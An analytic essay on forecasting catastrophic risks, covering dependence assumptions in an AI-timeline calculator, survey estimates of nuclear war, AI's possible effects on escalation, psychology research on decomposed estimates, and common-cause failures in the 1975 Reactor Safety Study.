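The makers did build in one dependence, between the risks in different years, by drawing "disaster-proneness" only once for each history in *A8 Math*. Over the full 60 years, a steady rate of 1% a year gives a 45% chance of nuclear war, while an even chance of 0.1% or 1.9% a year gives 37%. If the calculator drew one of the two rates afresh every year, the chance would be 45% again, because good and bad years would balance out within each history. The eight-point difference therefore comes entirely from keeping the same rate throughout a history, and it grows with time, being about twice the difference over 40 years.

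If each history keeps the rate it drew, surviving without a nuclear war is also evidence that the rate is low. About three quarters of the histories that reach 2070 without a nuclear war have the low rate, so a survivor in that year should estimate the risk at about 0.56% a year instead of 1%. Surviving the sixteen years from 2010 to 2026 lowers the estimate only to about 0.87%.

The calculator includes no such link between nuclear war and other disasters. It stops at the first disaster, which is a good answer to the objection that one disaster would change the chance of a second. But the two risks could still have common causes, such as hostile relations between great powers, which could make both nuclear war and engineered plagues more likely. With the earlier figures of 33.0% for nuclear war and 18.1% for other disasters by 2050, the chance of at least one is 45.1% if the two are independent,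 but 33.0% if the other disasters happen only in worlds that also have a nuclear war.

The makers acknowledge that their model also omits a link between human enhancement and risk. In the model, enhancement speeds up AI research but leaves the risks unchanged, although unusually able scientists could design dangerous pathogens as well as AI.

### What people now estimate for nuclear war

A user in 2009 had little to go on besides Hellman's estimate of 1% a year. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. They surveyed 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The median specialist gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The middle half of the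 specialists' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys and converted the answers to yearly rates. The 2024 rates below come from the same kind of conversion, assuming a constant risk.

| Who answered | Event | Median chance | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
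| 12 domain experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | More than ten million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

Much of the variation comes from the definitions, since a single attack is far more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. The calculator's question was about a war big enough to set back science worldwide, which is closest to the events in the last four rows. All four rates are well below Hellman's 1%. If the user replaces his figure with 0.25%, her estimated chance of nuclear war by 2050 falls from 33% to under 10%, and her estimated chance that something ends business as usual by then falls from 77% to about 70%.

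More recent evidence is less exact. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 447 strategists and foresight experts, 22% of whom expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons within ten years. That figure is a share of respondents, not a probability, because someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 1% would both answer no. The diplomatic position has worsened since the survey. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

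Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that low yearly rates still add up, so that a risk of one in a thousand a year comes to about 6% over 60 years and 10% over a century.

A median can also hide how little people agree. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), researchers gave groups of experts and forecasters hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance of each step upwards, given that the crisis had reached the step below:

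1. another hundred deaths
2. an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces
3. nuclear use by the adversary in the region
4. nuclear use by the United States
5. a nuclear strike on a US state

If a participant allows no shortcuts, putting 10% on every step implies a one in 100,000 chance of reaching the top, while putting 1% on every step implies one in ten billion. In one of the China scenarios, participants' answers spanned 20 orders of magnitude, probably partly because each person's estimates depend on one another. Someone who thinks leaders are cautious will give a low figure at every step, so the differences between people compound.

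### War and AI

*A10 Math* treats disasters and AI as independent. There are good reasons to expect nuclear war to affect AI, and AI to affect the risk of nuclear war, but not all of these effects would change the calculator's last graph.

A nuclear war on the scale the makers had in mind would halt AI research. This dependence does not distort the combined chance that something ends business as usual, because the war would already have ended it. It matters only to a user who assumes the graph for AI alone already accounts for disasters.

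AI's influence on war is different because it can begin before human-level AI arrives. Bunn lists the fear that an adversary is gaining dangerous capabilities as one motive for using nuclear weapons first. He was not writing specifically about AI, but a government might reason the same way if it believed its rival was close to building AI that would give it a decisive advantage.

The risk does not require AI that powerful. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing systems could speed up escalation, overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify the blind spots in human judgement. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways in which using AI in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. They consider this a more serious near-term route to global catastrophe than swarms of autonomous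 weapons, which are still too costly to compete with existing weapons of mass destruction.

An incident in spring 2026 partly illustrates the mechanism. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which relays CNN's account, describes the danger as existential. Preparations to stop one ship are weak evidence for that, and people have also produced false intelligence without AI. But the incident does show that the use of an ordinary language model moved one nuclear power closer to using force against another. The calculator's makers had assumed years earlier that AI and war could be treated separately.

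In a 2026 survey of 111 US national security practitioners, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. The nuclear questions went to a smaller group of 42 specialists, according to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, and 76% expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability. That effect would not necessarily be harmful, and the specialists disagreed about whether AI might strengthen deterrence.

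AI might also lower the risk. According to Perry World House, concern about AI has created momentum for international cooperation, which has already brought modest progress on nuclear risks outside the usual arms control talks. Agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than agreements on the weapons themselves. If so, advances in AI could frighten rivals into cooperating, although so far the evidence that they raise the risk seems stronger.

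Military rivalry can also speed up AI research even without a war. Maas and colleagues give the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, $1 billion American programme of the 1980s that aimed at full machine intelligence. It fell far short but still advanced the field. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later claimed that a single AI program for planning logistics in the 1991 Gulf War had repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI. DARPA had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim helps explain why governments kept funding AI research.

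Rivalry may therefore be a common cause that brings AI forward and makes war more likely. Suppose intense and mild rivalry are equally likely up to 2050. Under intense rivalry, the user gives AI a 70% chance and a disaster 60%; under mild rivalry, 48% and 30%. The averages are close to her original 58.9% and 45.1%. The chance that something ends business as usual falls only from 77% to 76%, and the chance of AI without any disaster from 32% to 31%. Replacing Hellman's estimate changed the results more, so a user would have gained more from refining the rate of nuclear war than from refining its correlation with AI.

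With the original figures, the chance of AI without a disaster could be anywhere from 14%, if disasters happen mainly in worlds that develop AI, to 55%, if they happen mainly in the others. Assuming independence gives 32%. Someone who believes that a race to human-level AI is itself the most likely cause of a great-power war should choose a figure well below that.

War is also less likely to delay AI if AI is due soon. The median practitioner in the Institute for Security and Technology survey gave 2032 as a best guess for artificial general intelligence, a term that overlaps with human-level AI. At 0.25% a year, the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war in the six years from 2026 is 1.5%, and even three times that rate gives only 4.4%. A smaller war could matter more, since the median specialist whom Williams and colleagues surveyed put a 25% chance on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030,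 and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. A conventional war might interrupt AI for several years without counting as a disaster in the calculator. A 2023 forecast that multiplied ten conditional probabilities put the chance of AI avoiding derailment by war at only 70%.

The same specialists also provided the kind of number the calculator lacked. The median specialist's risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would be 2.3 times as high given an invasion of Taiwan. If one person held all these median views, the risk would be 11.5% with an invasion and about 2.8% without one. The invasion itself may not cause the whole difference, because Williams and colleagues asked how forecasts would change on learning of it, and forecasters would also learn something about how willing China's leaders are to take risks. That is the right question for combining components, since two events are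 independent only if learning about one wouldn't change the forecast for the other, whether or not one causes the other.

### Numbers that users could change and a structure they could not

Users of the calculator could move every curve but could not link two of them. In the FAQ for The Uncertain Future, the makers defend a related restriction, on the shapes of the curves, by saying that "the world doesn't fit into a web app". They expected extra parameters to add many complications for little gain in realism. That may be true of the shapes, but it is less convincing for the links, since one more question, about neuroscience given enough hardware, could have moved the 2050 result to anywhere between 18% and 45%.

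A better defence is that the makers meant the calculator for exploring one's own beliefs. In the FAQ, they interpret probabilities as betting odds, which a person's choices between actions already imply and which are sometimes worth stating explicitly. A simple model can help people state those odds and find where they disagree, even if it isn't accurate.

But the fixed structure can mislead someone who uses the calculator in this way. Suppose a user's direct guess for brain-based AI by 2050 is 45%, because she believes that hardware and neuroscience will succeed or fail together. The calculator returns 31.5% because it does not account for that dependence. Its makers expected it to help people who combine the pieces badly in their heads, but this user combined them correctly, so trusting the calculator would make her forecast worse.

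People often disagree about a forecast's structure as well as its numbers. In the Carnegie Endowment workshops, participants could add shortcuts that skipped steps on the way to nuclear war. For the same North Korean crisis, one participant was almost certain that all-out war would follow directly from the opening incident, while another was certain that it would pass through every step. Each scenario produced at least five different opinions about the most likely path. A form that allowed only one path would have recorded these structural disagreements as differences in numbers.

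However, people sometimes give inconsistent answers when asked how variables are linked. Williams and colleagues had to discard at least one answer from 50 of their 151 participants because the answers contradicted each other or the participant's written reasons. For example, some participants gave a catastrophe a lower probability than their overall estimate both if an event happened and if it did not. The discarded answers were fewer than 5% of the total, but the participants were specialists and proven forecasters who typically spent nine hours on the surveys. Casual visitors to a website would probably make more mistakes.

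A user could get around much of the restriction by running the calculator more than once. In the level-of-detail example, she could first assume that a coarse copy is enough, which gives a 64% chance of brain-based AI by 2050, and then assume that it is not, which gives 10%. The average is 37%, the same as a model with the link would produce. The calculator's makers used this method for disaster-proneness. It also works for fast and slow technology, or for intense and mild rivalry, as long as the user changes every answer that the common cause affects. It does not work for a nuclear exchange that speeds up research, because the calculator stops when the war begins.

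## Experiments on estimating in parts

The Uncertain Future was built on the ideas that separate questions might make people count factors they usually neglect, and that the calculated answer might sometimes be better than a direct guess. Psychologists had been testing both ideas since the 1970s. They found that naming a factor makes people count it, sometimes too much, and that splitting a question improves some estimates and makes others worse.

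### Causes missing from a list

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the best-known experiment on naming factors, which they first published in 1978. They gave college students a fault tree for a car that would not start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. The full tree had six branches, including the battery and the ignition system, with particular faults under each, and a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

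Two more groups of students saw shorter trees, each with three of the six branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the listed branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. A student who noticed the gaps should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". With the full tree, students put 39.0% of failures under the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 7.8% under "all other problems". The group whose tree lacked those three branches should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but put only 14.0% there.

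| Who saw the shorter tree | Missing branches | What "other" should have received | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues judged them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because on the same shortened tree the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures into "other", and the students only 16%. Just 29 mechanics took part, 13 of them with the full tree, so chance could explain some of the difference. But in the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject also corrected more for missing branches,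 though still not completely.

In a second study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought a starting failure from any cause was less likely. If forecasters behave the same way, a questionnaire that leaves out one kind of disaster will lower their estimate of disasters in general. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of the 1978 paper, report that people also gave a branch more importance when the tree's design split it into two.

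Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the small share given to "other". People may fail to think of causes that aren't shown (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and so count an ignition fault that the tree omits under the engine (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Only the first is a failure of imagination. A visitor to a website about the future of AI might sensibly assume that its makers had asked about what mattered most.

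### Events described in more detail

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain such results by supposing that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s(A) is the support for description A and s(B) the support for its alternative B, then

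judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Listing the parts of an event can bring more evidence to mind. The support for "a disaster" can therefore be smaller than the total support for "a nuclear war, an engineered plague, an economic collapse or some other disaster", although both descriptions cover the same events.

Suppose that "a disaster" has a support of 20 and "no disaster" a support of 80, so a person gives disaster a 20% chance. If the longer description raises the support for disaster to 35, the judged chance rises to 35/115, or 30%. Describing the alternative in detail lowers the judged chance. If a list of ways for the world to stay peaceful and prosperous raises the support for "no disaster" from 80 to 120, the original 20% falls to 20/140, or 14%.

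With two possibilities, the judged probabilities still add up to 100%, but with three or more, the total can exceed 100% if people judge each one against all the rest. For example, suppose three periods for the arrival of AI are equally plausible, and each has a support of 1 when named. If "some other time" has a support of only 1.5, instead of the 2 that the other two periods have when named, the person gives each period 1/2.5, or 40%, for a total of 120%.

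The Uncertain Future described disruption in detail but included no questions about how business as usual might continue. Support theory predicts that such a questionnaire will raise the estimated chance of disruption. This prediction applies when an event is split into alternative ways it could happen. Splitting an event into required steps may instead make it seem too unlikely, an error some critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

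Tversky and Koehler also found that the totals exceeded 100% by more when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. Participants in the car study judged frequencies, and omissions still had a large effect. Forecasters can't easily turn AI timelines into frequencies, since human-level AI will arrive for the first time only once.

### The pull towards equal shares

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen describe another way a list can affect the answers. People dividing 100% among several categories seem to start with equal shares, then adjust them to fit what they know, but not by enough. Fox and Clemen call this bias partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the questioner divides up the possibilities. Their five studies covered both separate events and continuous quantities.

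A simple formula captures the idea. If n is the number of categories and w the weight that the person leaves on equal shares, then

answer = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × belief.

Suppose someone believes there is a 50% chance of human-level AI before 2050, and w is 0.25. One questionnaire gives the options "before 2050", "2050 to 2100" and "after 2100 or never". Equal shares would put a third of the probability before 2050, so the person's answer is 46%. Another questionnaire gives the options "before 2030", "2030 to 2040", "2040 to 2050" and "after 2050 or never". Equal shares would put three quarters of the probability before 2050, so the answer rises to 56%. The median date moves from after 2050 to before it, although the person's beliefs have not changed.

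Yes-or-no questions have two categories, so answers are pulled towards 50%. This matters most for unlikely events. If someone believes a disaster has a 2% chance, and w is only 0.1, they will answer 6.8%. For ten such disasters, treated as independent, the chance of at least one rises from 18% to 51%. A slight bias on each item in a long list of remote dangers can therefore produce an alarming total.

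Equal shares do not fully explain the results of the car study. The shortened trees had four categories, so an equal share was 25%. Someone who began at 25% and adjusted too little towards 46.8% should have given "other" a share between those two figures, but all three groups gave it less than 25%. Failing to think of the missing causes probably lowered their estimates further. Fox and Clemen also show that the earlier explanations, including availability and ambiguity, cannot fully account for the bias they found.

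The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also affected leading experts in decision analysis. According to Peer Community In, a service that reviews scientific papers, Ding and Feldman (2025) tested 603 Americans in a replication of four studies from an earlier paper by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. Partition dependence appeared in most scenarios, though the effects were smaller than in the original.

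The effect also persisted when money was at stake. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, describes an experiment in which people traded bets on the value of an event. The organisers divided the possible values into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for another. In a longer game, 456 players bet for several weeks on basketball wins and World Cup goals. In both markets, outcomes tended to trade at higher prices when the organisers listed them separately than when they combined them.

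Questioners can correct for some of this. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* aims to reduce partition dependence, and its model also combines a person's evidence with a pull towards equal shares. Under the formula above, suppose someone believes there is a 30% chance of AI by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2050. With w at 0.25, separate yes-or-no questions produce answers of 35% and 50%. Equal shares contribute 12.5 points to each answer, so subtracting one answer from the other removes that contribution. The difference is 15 points, three quarters of the 20 points the person believes. Estimates for other decades would shrink by the same fraction, so the questioner could still compare decades fairly.

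Naming a serious danger that people had forgotten will improve a forecast by bringing the danger closer to its proper weight, but naming a remote one may give it too much weight. Vivid dangers are especially likely to get too much, because people judge how likely events are partly by how easily examples come to mind. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, though stroke killed about 11 times as many Americans.

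### Whether the recombined answer is more accurate

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested how accurately 151 students at the Wharton business school could estimate quantities. About half answered questions directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States had produced in 1969. The others estimated the parts, such as the population, the share who smoked, how much each smoker used and how many cigarettes made a pound, and the researchers combined their answers. They scored each estimate by how many times too high or too low it was, so both 2 and 50 would score 5 if the right answer were 10.

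Splitting did better than direct estimation in 11 of 13 comparisons, and in nine of them the difference was statistically significant. For the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split ones. Splitting helped least on the easiest question, the number of American families, where both methods were typically off by a factor of 1.4 or less. It helped most on the hardest, the number of postcards Philadelphia schoolchildren had sent in for a radio contest. In one group, the median error on that question fell from a factor of 831 to 148, which was still too large for the estimates to be useful.

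The size of the benefit was unstable. Three groups answered the tobacco question directly, with only small changes in wording, and their median errors were 103, 18 and 9. Two of the three researchers and another professor split the questions for the students, before knowing the answers. In a side test, 11 students who devised their own splits did worse on both questions than 11 who were given ready-made ones, although the difference was small enough that it could have been chance.

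MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) reached a similarly favourable conclusion from 16 questions of the same type. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, later reanalysed those data, sorting the questions by the size of the true answer and by how much people disagreed. On six questions with answers above ten million and wide disagreement, such as the number of cigarettes, the average direct estimate was wrong by a factor of 99 and the average split estimate by a factor of 3. On five questions with smaller answers and closer agreement, such as the number of physicians, the direct estimates were slightly better, wrong by a factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for the split estimates.

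MacGregor and Armstrong chose these categories after they had the original results, so they needed new data to test the pattern. They recruited 280 people through advertisements in a student newspaper at the University of Oregon and gave them ten new questions, in either direct or split form.

| Question | True answer | Error, direct | Error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
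| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
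| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting reduced the error on five of the six questions with large answers, and increased it on three of the four with small ones. Three of the five reductions were statistically clear, those for area, car accidents and wheat. MacGregor and Armstrong call the gain on the large numbers roughly twentyfold, but they reached that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing the factors gives a typical improvement of about fourfold, and reduces their 458% increase in error on the small numbers to about 50%.

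MacGregor and Armstrong's explanation is that people have little feeling for very large numbers, so a good split replaces one such number with several they can judge. For example, the 1975 paper misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the error without anyone questioning it.

The experiment also tested how well people judged their own accuracy. Those who answered directly expected 38.9% of their estimates to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% did. With split questions, people expected 32.6% of their estimates to be that close, and 9.0% were. They were a little less overconfident, mostly because the extra work made them less sure of themselves.

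The makers of The Uncertain Future wanted users to compare the calculated answer with a direct guess. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, people in a 1991 study who were given two estimates of the same quantity from different methods generally settled on a value in between. This is reasonable when neither method is clearly better. But on the car accidents question, where one method was wrong by a factor of 93 and the other by a factor of 1.9, it would have lost much of the gain in accuracy.

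### How errors cancel or add up

Armstrong and colleagues had expected errors in the parts to offset one another. If one part is 20% too high and another 20% too low, their product is only 4% too low, but if both are 20% too high, the product is 44% too high.

The same logic applies to larger errors. Suppose an answer is the product of k parts, the logarithm of each part has an error with standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the error in the answer's logarithm is then

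k × σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If three parts are each typically wrong by a factor of two and their errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 3.3. The factor rises to 5.5 if the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.5, and to 8 if it is 1. At a correlation of −0.5, the errors cancel completely. If a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of five, splitting the question gives a better estimate when the errors are independent but a slightly worse one when their correlation is 0.5.

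The Argentine immigrants question failed for related reasons. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so the parts were no easier to estimate. MacGregor and Armstrong also found that the errors were not independent. They had assumed that Americans would know one of the parts, the population of the United States, but the median estimate was wrong by a factor of nearly two. An experimenter could have fixed this by supplying the population.

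Probabilities allow another kind of split. The forecaster picks a related event B and estimates the target event A with and without it:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B).

In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988), Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer derive an expression for how the random error in a split estimate depends on the characteristics of the separate judgements. Random error is the part that would change if the same person answered again on another day. Some of it can cancel because the formula for P(A) is a weighted average.

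Suppose every judgement has a random error of 10 percentage points, B has a 50% chance, and A has a 60% chance with B and 40% without it. If the errors are independent, averaging the two conditional judgements reduces their error to about 7 points. The error in P(B) adds little, because A depends only weakly on B. If A instead has an 80% chance with B and 20% without it, the error in P(B) matters more, and the total error is about 9 points. If the errors in the two conditional judgements are perfectly correlated, averaging does not reduce their error. The total error is then about 10 points when A depends weakly on B and 12 when it depends strongly, so estimating in parts is no better than guessing the chance of A directly.

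The method has worked at least on general knowledge. Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, gave graduate business students 32 questions in two experiments. Conditional judgements were more accurate than direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. But asking people twice only reveals errors that change between the two occasions, so it would not show that someone is always too optimistic about technology.

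### Conditional trees

The algebra above implies that a split reduces random error least when B matters most to A. Forecasters may still want to ask about such an event, because they will eventually learn whether it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to find useful events of this kind. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified Bayesian networks of forecasting questions, and tried the method on the debate about risks from AI.

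According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions on a public forecasting site, the study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled general forecasters. The final question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus invited the public to forecast that event and the four earlier indicators the study had found most informative. For each indicator, visitors also estimated the chance of catastrophe if the indicator came true and if it did not.

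An indicator that would greatly raise a forecast may still be uninformative on average if it is unlikely to come true. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 5% chance. One indicator has a 20% chance of coming true, and would raise the forecast to 15% if it did and lower it to 2.5% if it did not. Learning the answer would move the forecast by 4 percentage points on average. Another indicator might raise the forecast to 50% but have only a 1% chance of coming true, so learning the answer would move the forecast by less than 1 point on average.

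Conditional trees include the links between components that The Uncertain Future left out. They also identify indicators for forecasters to watch, which a product of independent probabilities cannot do. But an indicator counts as informative if forecasters expect to change their minds when they learn the outcome, so it is useful for locating disagreements but does not establish that the conditional forecasts are accurate. Nobody can fully score the final question until 2100, so for now the evidence that conditional questions improve accuracy comes from general-knowledge tests.

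### AI systems that split questions

Some recent AI forecasting systems split a question into components, but they may also average many forecasts, have models criticise one another's reasoning, and reconcile the answers from different methods. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a good score for the whole system how much the splitting contributed. To measure that, they would have to give the same model the same questions and evidence with and without the splitting, as Armstrong and colleagues did with two groups of students.

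Almanac questions would be a poor test, because a language model may have memorized answers such as the area of the United States. Questions about events after the model's training would be better, if the model could not look up the outcomes. A researcher could use the same questions to test for list effects by merging and separating the possible answers. Averaging many runs of one model would reduce random error but would not remove a bias shared by all the runs.

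### From almanacs to AI timelines

The accuracy experiments used questions whose parts give the right answer if people estimate each one correctly. For example, the number of high-school students who drop out is exactly the number of high-school students multiplied by the share who drop out. A forecast of AI, however, can be wrong even if every listed estimate is right, because researchers may find a route that the forecaster did not list.

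Another difference is the size of the numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting a question to get rid of extreme numbers, but the split in The Uncertain Future introduced one. To forecast a date, which people find easy to picture, users had to estimate how many operations per second a brain performs. Splitting the Argentine immigrants question also introduced a larger number, since the answer was in the thousands but the calculation involved a population in the hundreds of millions.

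Exponential growth turns large errors in computing power into smaller errors in time, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks. Kurzweil's and Bostrom's estimates of the brain's needs differed by almost five powers of ten, which equals only about 24 years of progress, while the direct estimates for AI by other designs had medians more than a century apart. By this rough measure, the computing component was easier to estimate than the date.

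The neuroscience component was probably no easier to estimate than the arrival of AI itself, because users had to say when people would know enough to copy a brain. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest checking such cases before splitting the question, by comparing how much people disagree about the whole, about each part and about the recombined answer. If they disagree least about the whole, the direct question is the better one. Researchers could run this test on AI timelines without waiting for AI to arrive. But close agreement about a part doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, because forecasters who share the same optimism may all be wrong.

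## The Reactor Safety Study, where events tested an independence assumption

Most forecasts of human-level AI are for dates that have not yet arrived, so it is hard to tell how much error the independence assumption has introduced. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they tried to estimate the chance that the core of a power reactor would melt. This had never happened in a commercial reactor of the type they were studying, so they built the estimate from components whose failures they could count. A fire in 1975 and a partial meltdown in 1979 then tested their work.

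In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to lead a study of reactor safety. He planned to combine the failure probabilities of countless chains of components, an approach that Wellock calls novel in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took three years and cost about $4 million.

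### From component failures to a core melt

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains in an appendix that earlier safety analyses specified enough backup equipment to keep the safety systems working and did not consider the total failure of those systems further. Rasmussen's team treated every failure as possible and gave it a probability.

The team used two kinds of diagram. One, the event tree, starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Each path through the tree is a possible accident. The team calculated the path's probability by the chain rule, so the emergency cooling's chance of failure could depend on whether the sprays inside the containment building worked.

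Fault trees, like the one for the car that would not start, work backwards from a failure. In the study's simplified example, the safety systems lose electric power if either their alternating current or their direct current fails. If each failure has a probability of 0.001, the probability of losing power is about 0.002. The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail. The engineers continued down the tree until they reached parts with known failure rates, such as pumps and valves. These rates often came from other industries' records.

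The ranges for most failure rates spanned a factor of 10 or 100. The team gave each rate a lognormal distribution and combined the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. The team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. For the 100 reactors that the team expected by about 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance of a core melt each year.

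### Why backups have to be independent

If two safety systems each fail once in 1,000 demands and are independent, they fail together once in a million. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a common cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Adding a third system of the same kind would lower the rate of joint failure to one in a billion if the systems were independent, but would leave it almost unchanged if they shared the common cause, because that cause would disable all three.

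Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) point out in the official review of the study, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that independence also gives engineers time to learn. Suppose an accident requires three independent failures, each with a one in 100 chance on each demand. Over 10,000 demands, each failure would happen about 100 times, while the chance of an accident would reach only 1%. But a common cause can produce all three failures the first time it occurs.

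### The fire at Browns Ferry

Rasmussen's team was revising its published draft when a fire broke out at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, on 22 March 1975. Construction work on a third reactor started the fire while two others were running, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (1975). A worker was holding a candle near cable seals to see whether leaking air made it flicker. The flame came too close and set fire to the sealing material, according to *Fission Stories #98* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety. The fire burned for nearly seven hours.

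The fire began in a room full of cables below the reactors' shared control room. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes how it damaged the cables of safety systems and their backups, disabling all of the emergency core cooling for one reactor and most of it for the other. The plant had violated rules meant to keep such cables apart. At the worst point, operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, which they needed to keep the pressure low, and their only source of fresh water was a pump intended for another purpose and too small for the long term. Workers repaired the valves in time, and no fuel melted.

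In the final version of the study, Rasmussen's team calculated that a fire like this one had a one in 300 chance of leading to a core melt. For part of the calculation, they assumed that the last four relief valves, which had failed after five and a half hours, failed at random with an average life of that length. This gave the valves a 63% chance of failing sooner. But the valves worked by compressed air from a common tank, and the air ran out because the operators had used the valves so often. Lewis and colleagues compared the team's reasoning to seeing a car go 250 miles on a full tank and giving it a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

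### How the study had treated common causes

A reader of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study would not have picked out fire as an important way for an accident to begin. The study does warn that assuming all failures are independent can cause serious errors, and it has an appendix on common causes. But the team quantified common causes only in accident sequences it had already selected for other reasons, so it could have dismissed a sequence as negligible even though a common cause made it likely.

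Where the team could not calculate the effect of a common cause, it sometimes took a midpoint between two limits. The most disputed example concerned three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. Each rod failed about once in 10,000 demands. The lower limit assumed that the rods failed independently, so all three would fail together once in a trillion demands. The upper limit assumed that all three failed on 1% of the occasions when one did, which gives once in a million. The team multiplied the two limits and took the square root, which gives once in a billion.

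Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two limits would have been about one in two million, 500 times higher than the one in a billion the procedure gave. An average weighted by how likely each limit was to be right would give one in a billion only for someone 99.9% sure of independence. The team claimed some experimental support for the 1% figure, but had no evidence to justify such confidence in independence.

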